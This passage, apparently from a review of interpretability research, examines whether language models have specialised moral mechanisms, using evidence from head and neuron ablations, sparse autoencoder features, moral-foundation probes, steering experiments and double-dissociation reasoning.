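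Single neurons were more specific. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did. The sets of neurons for different tasks barely overlapped, except for the easy and hard versions of the same science test. Moral and etiquette phrases that share sentence patterns and answer words are probably more like those two versions than like addition and science, so even their neurons are likely to overlap considerably.

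### Features that follow the word

The sparse autoencoder features from the earlier search mostly respond to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues tested them in 14 autoencoders, which covered seven of the models. When a prompt ended in "is morally", the features were 70 to 99 percent as active for descriptive phrases as for moral ones. For example, a phrase about a harvest after steady rain activated them. Without "morally", their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its former level.

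Changing the word or its position gave more detailed results. The last column shows the number of autoencoders in which more features separated moral pairs from other norms than separated any two kinds of norm from the other two.

| Wording | Activity of the original features on moral pairs | Autoencoders in which moral pairs stand apart |
|---|---|---|
| "... is morally" | 100% | 12 of 14 |
| "... is ethically" | 79% | 7 of 14 |
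| "... is socially" | 50% | 2 of 14 |
| "... is logically" | 31% | 0 of 14 |
| "Morally speaking, ... is" | 18% | 9 of 14 |
| "... is" | 16% | 3 of 14 |

(The activity figures are medians for the ten autoencoders at layer 7 or deeper.)

The original features depend on the last word, since "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence hardly activates them, but a moral word in either position can produce the separation in the last column. That separation may reflect something particular to morality, or it may only show that "morally" fits moral phrases better than phrases about hedges. Some evidence supports the second explanation. With "socially", the etiquette pairs separated from the other norms in five autoencoders, but they did so in none with "morally", "logically" or no such word.

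Adding "morally" also changes the model's verdicts. It raised the median gap from 0.71 to 1.00 for moral pairs and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.37 for descriptive ones, while the gap for other norms hardly changed. Dasdan and colleagues describe a possible "vocabulary trap", in which incidental wording changes a model's verdict by activating features associated with that wording. These figures don't demonstrate such a trap, because "morally" isn't incidental wording when it changes the question the model has to answer.

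All the feature results are weaker evidence about the models than the results for heads. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 autoencoders reproduced the difference between the two versions of a pair with more error than a prediction of no difference would have given.

### What is specific to moral pairs

The models distinguish morality from other standards. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then asked them to complete "[phrase] is a matter of". Among the words for the five standards, each model gave the highest probability to the annotators' choice for 81 to 92 percent of the phrases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Without the examples, the figure was 54 to 76 percent. The mistakes were understandable, such as confusing etiquette with taste.

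The information is present even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. To detect it, the researchers used a *Jacobian lens*, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens estimates which words a model is about to produce by replacing all the remaining layers with one matrix, J. This matrix records how much, on average, each number in the final hidden state changes when a number in the current one changes. Apart from some rescaling, the direction for moral words at a layer is

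d = Jᵀ(w_moral − w_other)

where w_moral and w_other are the output weights for words naming morality and words naming the other standards.

They then removed this direction from the last token's hidden state, reversed it, or exchanged it for the direction of another standard. They did this in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, using prompts without "morally". In seven of them, removing or exchanging the direction lowered the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11 percent. The gap on other norms fell by about half as much in three of the models and not at all in the rest, and descriptive pairs barely changed. Double dipping can't explain this result, because the direction comes from the vocabulary, not the test pairs.

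This is good evidence that these models use information about the moral standard when they judge. That information has a small influence compared with the shared machinery. The loss of 2 to 11 percent reduces a typical gap of 0.71 by only about 0.01 to 0.08. In many of the same models, reversing the direction for approving words late in the network reversed most or all of the gap. The 2 to 11 percent may be an understatement, since the researchers changed only one layer at a time and later layers could restore some of the information from other tokens. With "morally" in the prompt, though, the drop was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

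Neurons and features showed effects of similar size. The researchers used half of the pairs to choose the 25 neurons per layer that best separated moral pairs from other norms. In the other half, they replaced those neurons' activity with its average. This lowered the moral gap by 5 to 9 percent in four Llama models and left the other gaps almost unchanged. Features chosen in the same way lowered the moral gap by 5 to 10 percent in 4 of 10 autoencoders. Both results come from prompts without "morally".

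The neurons may respond to the situations that moral phrases describe rather than to morality itself. Liga and colleagues tested this with "twins", two pairs about the same act that differ only in who bears the consequences. For example, one twin is about someone who drives off without fastening their child's seatbelt, a moral matter, and the other is about someone who doesn't fasten their own, a matter of prudence. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the neurons lowered the moral gap by 5.9 percent and the prudential gap by 5.4 percent. Most of the apparent moral specificity therefore seems to come from subjects such as danger and injury.

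The models themselves responded differently to the twins. The gap was reliably larger for the moral twin in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, and reliably smaller in none. So the models' judgments were often harsher for a risk to others than for the same risk to oneself, and the parts that the researchers located explain very little of that difference. Whatever produces it may be the most promising place to look for moral specificity, because the twins are closely matched in subject and wording.

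### The same reading from any ten heads

Liga and colleagues trained a linear classifier on what the ten original heads add to the last token's hidden state, using prompts without "morally". It identified which of the five standards a phrase fell under 83 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Removing the same heads also weakens moral verdicts, but these two results are not enough to show that the heads judge acts by recognising moral content.

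But the classifier was also right 83 percent of the time when it used the output of ten random heads. The hidden states of earlier tokens already contain much information about the subject of the phrase, and nearly any small set of heads will pass some of it on. Accuracy rose to 91 percent when the classifier used the full hidden state after the deepest of the ten heads.

The standard can be read from these heads, and the model uses them to reach its verdict, but these two facts don't show that the model uses the standard it could read there. The heads carry the same share of the effect whichever standard applies. The experiment with the direction for moral words tests more directly whether the standard matters, although it changed the hidden state and not the output of these heads.

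### Single words and harder choices

The main results come from short English phrases and the probabilities of words like "good" and "wrong", so they don't show whether the heads help the model evaluate or help it produce evaluative words. To test this, Liga and colleagues showed both versions of each pair as "Option A" and "Option B" and had the model complete "I choose Option". Removing the ten heads reduced the gap by 24 percent on moral pairs and 21 percent on other norms, compared with 5 and 7 percent for random heads. But it reduced the gap more than removing any of the random sets did in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs and seven on other norms. In two tuned models, removing the ten heads increased the gap.

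Two of those six models, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, also failed a control task once the ten heads were removed. The task was only to say which option contained a given word, so these two models may need the heads for any choice between options. The other four models provide better evidence that choosing the better act depends on these heads in particular. It is uncertain whether the same heads matter when a model acts without first calling anything right or wrong.

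The instruction-tuned models completed raw text without their usual chat format, and none of the 14 models reasoned in writing before answering. Long deliberation about a promise or a conflict of duties could involve parts that a seven-word phrase does not. Larger models might also have room for more specialised parts. Specificity shows no sign of increasing with size between 1 and 14 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to predict what happens in much larger models.

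Finally, the ten heads account for only part of each verdict, since removing them leaves about three-quarters of the gap or more in the typical model. Removing the ten heads with the largest shares eliminated a median of 41 percent of the gap with "morally" in the prompt, but those heads were no more specific to morality (ratios of 1.04 with the word and 0.90 without). The rest of the verdict depends on other heads and on feed-forward blocks, where the searches for specific neurons covered only a few hundred per model. These tests could all have missed a moral mechanism that is spread thinly over many neurons or works only in harder cases.

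## Do separate moral directions amount to moral modules?

A model could lack a mechanism for morality as a whole and still have several narrower ones, for care, fairness, loyalty and so on. Moral Foundations Theory proposes something like this for people. Two recent studies find a separate direction for each foundation in the hidden states of language models. This doesn't show that each foundation has its own mechanism, because a direction only describes where information lies in the hidden state, and the same heads and neurons may process information from many directions.

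### Why almost everything gets its own direction

Researchers compare two directions a and b by their *cosine similarity*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0. The cosine of two random directions in a d-dimensional space averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The hidden states of OLMo-2 1B have 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.022. Fewer than one random pair in 100,000 would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

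We should therefore expect a low cosine for any two unrelated properties, such as a sentence's tense and its topic. A low cosine is also weak evidence that the network processes the two properties separately. A neuron first computes a weighted sum w · h of the numbers in the hidden state h. If its weights are w = v_care + v_loyalty, the neuron responds to both care and loyalty, even if the two directions are exactly perpendicular. Removing it would affect judgments about both.

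### Six probes in OLMo-2

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the six foundations on 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences. He then compared the probes' directions with those of probes for six non-moral features: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

| Probes | Mean cosine between directions |
|---|---|
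| Six non-moral properties, each with its own matched neutral texts | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations, each with its own matched neutral texts | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral properties, all with the same neutral texts | 0.53 |

The matched texts matter because reusing one set of neutral texts creates a large overlap by itself, as the last row shows. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the foundations have distinct directions with a shared moral component.

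The 0.26 is strong evidence that the directions overlap, but it is less clear what they share. Unlike the non-moral properties, which have little to do with one another, the foundations are all varieties of one subject. Their directions might share a component for that reason alone, as directions for six kinds of illness might. The moral sentences are also probably more emotionally charged than the neutral ones, which could explain some of the overlap. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he did not run the control for this, which would use sentence pairs that differ in pleasantness without raising a moral issue.

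The six directions may also be less distinct than their cosines suggest. Errors in estimating a direction lower its cosine with other directions, because errors in 2,048 dimensions mostly point in unrelated ways. If the model had just one moral direction, each probe's direction had a cosine of 0.51 with it, and the errors were independent, the probes' directions would have a cosine of about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26 with one another. Six noisy estimates of a single direction could therefore produce the same figure as separate directions for six foundations.

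To check that the directions were stable, Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly resampled the 32 pairs, retrained each probe and compared the new direction with the original. In the layers he relies on, the average cosine was mostly between 0.80 and 0.85. But the resamples reuse the same pairs, so the new directions would partly match the original even if it were mostly error. If a direction is the average difference over 32 pairs, the expected cosine is about 0.71 even when the differences have nothing in common. (The figure for trained probes may be somewhat different.) A better test would be to train two care probes on separate sets of pairs and check whether they are more similar to each other than to a loyalty probe.

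His closest approach to that test is a comparison with other researchers' published vignettes. In OLMo-2 7B, the care direction from the vignettes had a cosine of only 0.19 with the care direction from his own sentences. For the other foundations, the cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. The cosines between directions for *different* foundations within his own dataset, computed by the same method, averaged 0.41. The choice of texts therefore seems to affect a direction at least as much as the choice of foundation. Some of the gap must come from noise, because he used only five vignettes per foundation. The method also compared every foundation with the same neutral texts, which raises the cosines within a dataset.

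Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the division that Moral Foundations Theory draws between foundations that protect individuals (here care, fairness and liberty) and those that bind groups, but his test could hardly have confirmed it. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, even if the predicted split fits best. The actual values were 0.40 or higher. In a more informative analysis, he clustered the hidden states of the moral sentences without using their labels, and the clusters barely matched the foundations (a score of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match). The foundations can be read from the model's hidden states, but they are not the main way in which the hidden states of moral sentences differ.

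He also tested what happens when two foundations conflict, as when a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. He used 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and trained a probe to separate each set from neutral texts. He then calculated how much of each dilemma's direction lies in the plane of its two foundations:

S = ‖projection of v_dilemma onto the plane of v_care and v_authority‖²

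where v_dilemma has length 1. S averaged 0.091 over all layers, compared with 0.039 for planes of two foundations not involved in the dilemma. A dilemma's direction thus contains something of its own foundations, but about 90 percent of it lies elsewhere.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remainder represents the conflict itself. It could also reflect a difference in style, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the foundation sentences are plain statements. It could also be estimation error, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. Testing stories in the same style with only one foundation at stake would help separate these explanations.

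### Sixty-four experts

*Mixture-of-experts* language models seem well suited to having moral modules. They replace each feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for experts that specialize in morality in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each and uses eight experts per token.

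He trained a separate probe on the output of every expert. Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 classified sentences as moral or neutral with more than 75 percent accuracy, and at layer 14 even the least accurate probe reached 84 percent. Which experts had the most accurate probes changed almost at random from one training checkpoint to the next. He concludes that the model has no moral experts.

Reblitz-Richardson's experiment can't show whether some experts matter far more than others for moral answers; only removing experts would reveal that. The experiment bypassed the router and gave all the experts in a layer the same averaged hidden state, which already contained the moral information. Even an expert with random weights would probably leave such a clear distinction readable, so the uniform accuracy across experts mainly shows that they don't erase the information.

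The router provides more direct evidence. The largest difference in any expert's routing probability between moral and neutral texts was 1.8 percentage points, which he calls negligible. But with 64 experts, the average probability is only 1.6 percent, so a change of that size could more than double an expert's share. The 1.8-point difference is also the largest of 1,024, and some of those would be relatively large by chance alone. The result therefore doesn't show whether routing differs between moral and neutral texts.

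### Pushing one foundation at a time

Yu and colleagues have extended their study from two models to 14, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. For each of five moral foundations, the researchers used a direction that runs from breaches of social norms to violations of that foundation. They tested whether these directions could separate Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation.

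In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the care direction separated posts about care well, but the fairness direction worked poorly and pointed the wrong way in some layers. The researchers also measured how well a direction computed between two foundations separated posts about one from posts about the other. Loyalty and authority were hardly distinguishable in any of the 14 models, at most 0.27 standard deviations apart. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12.

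Yu and colleagues regard the separate directions as support for theories that morality has several irreducible parts, against the view that all morality reduces to harm. But this is weak evidence, because unrelated topics would also have separate directions. Loyalty and authority also nearly merge, which counts against five distinct mechanisms. This fits the results for OLMo-2 1B, where those two foundations had the highest cosine similarity of any pair in the last layer (0.42). The studies disagree about sanctity, which most often clustered with care in OLMo-2.

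Subtracting breaches of social norms is a good way to remove what all rule-breaking has in common, but it leaves a difference in seriousness, as in the brain study by Khoudary and colleagues. Yu and colleagues found no consistent difference in emotional tone between their texts about moral violations and those about social breaches. The acts could still differ in seriousness, since a text can describe a serious act in neutral words.

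Next, the researchers steered the models by adding a foundation's direction to the hidden state, at up to 20 percent of the state's typical length, and measured the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the care direction raised the care score nearly six times as steeply as the authority direction raised the authority score. Replacing each direction with a combination of ten sparse autoencoder features increased the effect for authority more than fivefold. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning merges authority with the model's ordinary norms, but that the features can still influence it.

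The main steering experiment can't show whether the effects were specific, because the researchers scored only the foundation they were steering toward. If steering toward care raised the scores for all five foundations, it would still count as a success for care. Some spillover is likely from the geometry alone. Adding α·v_care to a hidden state also moves it by α·cos(v_care, v_loyalty) along the loyalty direction, which is about a quarter of the distance it moves along the care direction if the cosine is 0.26. Later layers could add further effects.

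In another experiment, they steered the models from authority toward care and gave them a questionnaire about Schwartz's broader values. On each of six measures, 10 or 11 of the 14 models changed in the direction psychologists would predict, such as toward concern for everyone's welfare and away from conformity. This makes it unlikely that steering only affects answers to one questionnaire, and it shows that steering toward care also changes other values.

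Yu and colleagues tested performance on non-moral tasks with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Accuracy fell by at most 2.25 percentage points when they steered 11 of the models with directions, and by at most 3.45 points when they steered four models with features. These losses are small, but one of the 11 models scored only 26 percent before steering, about what guessing would give on questions with four options, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The test is also too remote from morality to establish specificity, because steering toward care could change every judgment about manners without affecting answers about chemistry.

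Reblitz-Richardson compared effects across moral foundations in OLMo-2 7B. Removing a foundation's direction affected text about that foundation more than text about the others, and the effect of adding the direction was also selective. He calls these checks preliminary because he did not compare them with random directions and the largest steering effects came at strengths far outside the model's normal range. If the results hold up, they would show that the directions carry different information to the output, but a single mechanism could still turn all of that information into verdicts.

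### What damage can show

Neuropsychologists use patterns of damage to argue that two abilities depend on different mechanisms. An injury that impairs moral judgment but leaves arithmetic intact produces a *single dissociation*, which may mean only that moral judgment is the more fragile ability. If a different injury impairs arithmetic but leaves moral judgment intact, fragility can't explain both results. Together, the two results form a *double dissociation*. For example, some patients have lost the ability to recognise faces but not objects, and a few have the opposite impairment.

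In a double dissociation, one kind of damage impairs the first of two tasks but not the second, and another kind does the reverse. The patients described earlier with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or the hippocampus don't show this pattern, because both groups differ from healthy people in their answers to the same sort of dilemma, though in opposite ways.

Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two modules. Consider a hypothetical network in which part A carries 60 percent of the signal for moral verdicts and 40 percent of the signal for verdicts about manners, while part B carries the rest. The network gets each kind of verdict right as long as it has more than half of the signal for it. Removing A would therefore disrupt only moral verdicts, and removing B would disrupt only verdicts about manners, even though both parts contribute to both.

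| Part removed | Signal left for morals | Signal left for manners |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% (fails) | 60% (succeeds) |
| B | 60% (succeeds) | 40% (fails) |

Removing A affects only moral verdicts, and removing B affects only verdicts about manners. Yet each part contributes to both.

David Plaut found a similar result in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), using a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage elsewhere did the opposite, even though the network had no separate components for the two kinds of word. Plaut also found that equally severe lesions could have quite different effects, so two unusual patients might form a double dissociation partly by chance. This is much less of a problem for language models, because researchers can repeat an ablation on as many sets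 of parts as they like.

Martha Farah raised another objection in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994). Removing one part of an interactive system can disrupt the others, whereas the usual reasoning assumes that the undamaged parts keep working as before. One of her examples is a network that stores knowledge about how things look and what they do. Most of what it stores about living things is visual, so damage to visual knowledge impairs its knowledge of living things in general, including what they do. A researcher could easily mistake this for the loss of a module for living things.

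Remote effects of this kind also occur in language models, for example when backup heads take over from missing ones. In a model, though not in a patient, a researcher can measure these effects by removing a part and holding later parts at their original values. If the impairment disappears, it came from changes in those later parts.

### Neurons for language

Language is probably the best-supported example of specialised parts in language models, and it shows what the moral studies lack. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks belong to four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers estimated how much every neuron contributes, disabled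 the top 0.1 percent, and measured how much accuracy fell on every other task.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These are double dissociations between whole domains. Each domain's tasks depended most on that domain's neurons, and the pattern was similar in all six models. The neurons also mattered for tasks the researchers had not used to select them, which makes it less likely that they serve only one format or set of words.

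Han and colleagues disabled neurons by giving them the values they had on a matched text with a different answer. This can miss a neuron that does the same essential work for both texts, like part C in the earlier four-part model. The researchers got similar results when they used zeros or averages instead, so their result doesn't depend on the choice of replacement values.

Even so, calling these neurons a language module would overstate their role. Disabling them mostly caused grammatical errors and left reasoning intact, but a model that lost its whole capacity for language should also fail at reasoning problems, because it couldn't understand the words. These neurons may therefore handle grammatical form, such as the choice between "is" and "are", more than comprehension.

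Other studies find less clear divisions. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for grammar and word meaning overlapped little with circuits for reasoning and factual knowledge, or with one another. But the grammar and word-meaning circuits performed one another's tasks better than they performed the reasoning and factual ones, which suggests that different parts can do related work.

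The results also depend on how many units a researcher removes. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5 percent of units most important for grammar lowered performance by 5.3 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for random units. Removing the top 5 percent lowered it by 15.2 percent, only slightly more than the 12.7 percent for random units. Different kinds of grammatical agreement also shared units in that study, so moral judgments and judgments about manners may share units too, even in a model that separates grammar from arithmetic.

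Double dissociations are also harder to find between closely related abilities. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes an attempt to separate English from Chinese in 17 models. Removing the neurons selected for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in every model. Removing the neurons selected for English reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five models, so those five showed a double dissociation.

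None of the 46 tasks in Han and colleagues' study was about morality, and no study of morality has results as broad. A comparable experiment would identify neurons using one kind of moral task, such as completing a sentence, and test them on other kinds, such as choosing between two actions or giving advice. It would also identify neurons for manners, prudence and taste, and check whether removing them leaves moral judgments intact. The closest evidence so far is the small effect that Liga and colleagues got by disabling selected neurons, but the effect was not specific to morality in their closest comparison.

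### Specialised parts or one evaluator?

The best case for partial modularity starts with small units, which tend to be more specific than large ones. Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks often serve many tasks, but Han and colleagues found neurons that matter mainly for one domain. Models' judgements are also harsher for some risks to others than for the same risks to oneself, so their internal processing must distinguish the two. A few neurons could respond to harm to others, or to betrayal, and do little else, even if the rest of the network is general-purpose. By the weaker standards of modularity, such as functional specialisation, those neurons might count as moral modules.

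Another possibility is that the model has one system for evaluating anything, and moral information is only one of its inputs. In a simplified form,

verdict = −(w₁ · harm + w₂ · betrayal + w₃ · rudeness + w₄ · carelessness + …)

Each input has its own direction, because the inputs would otherwise be mixed up, but the same heads and neurons add them together. This explains why the same ten heads matter for theft and for bad manners, why pushing along one shared direction makes verdicts of every kind more favourable, and why removing information about the moral standard has only a small effect. It also predicts the steering results, because increasing one input changes the verdict even without a separate moral mechanism.

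The two accounts are compatible if the specialised neurons supply the inputs and a general system combines them. For now, the evidence for the general system is much stronger, although it comes mainly from short phrases and models with at most 14 billion parameters. The language results come from larger models, where specialisation might go further.

A double dissociation between care and loyalty would not show whether they have separate mechanisms of judgment or only separate inputs to one mechanism. Suppose a single system reaches its verdicts by adding up inputs such as "harm" and "betrayal". Setting "harm" to zero would remove its objection to cruelty but not to betrayal, and setting "betrayal" to zero would do the reverse. A researcher would find two separate directions and a perfect double dissociation within that one system. Damaging the part that adds up the inputs would be more revealing.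 If that impaired verdicts about cruelty, betrayal and bad manners alike, the moral foundations would have separate inputs but no separate mechanisms of judgment.
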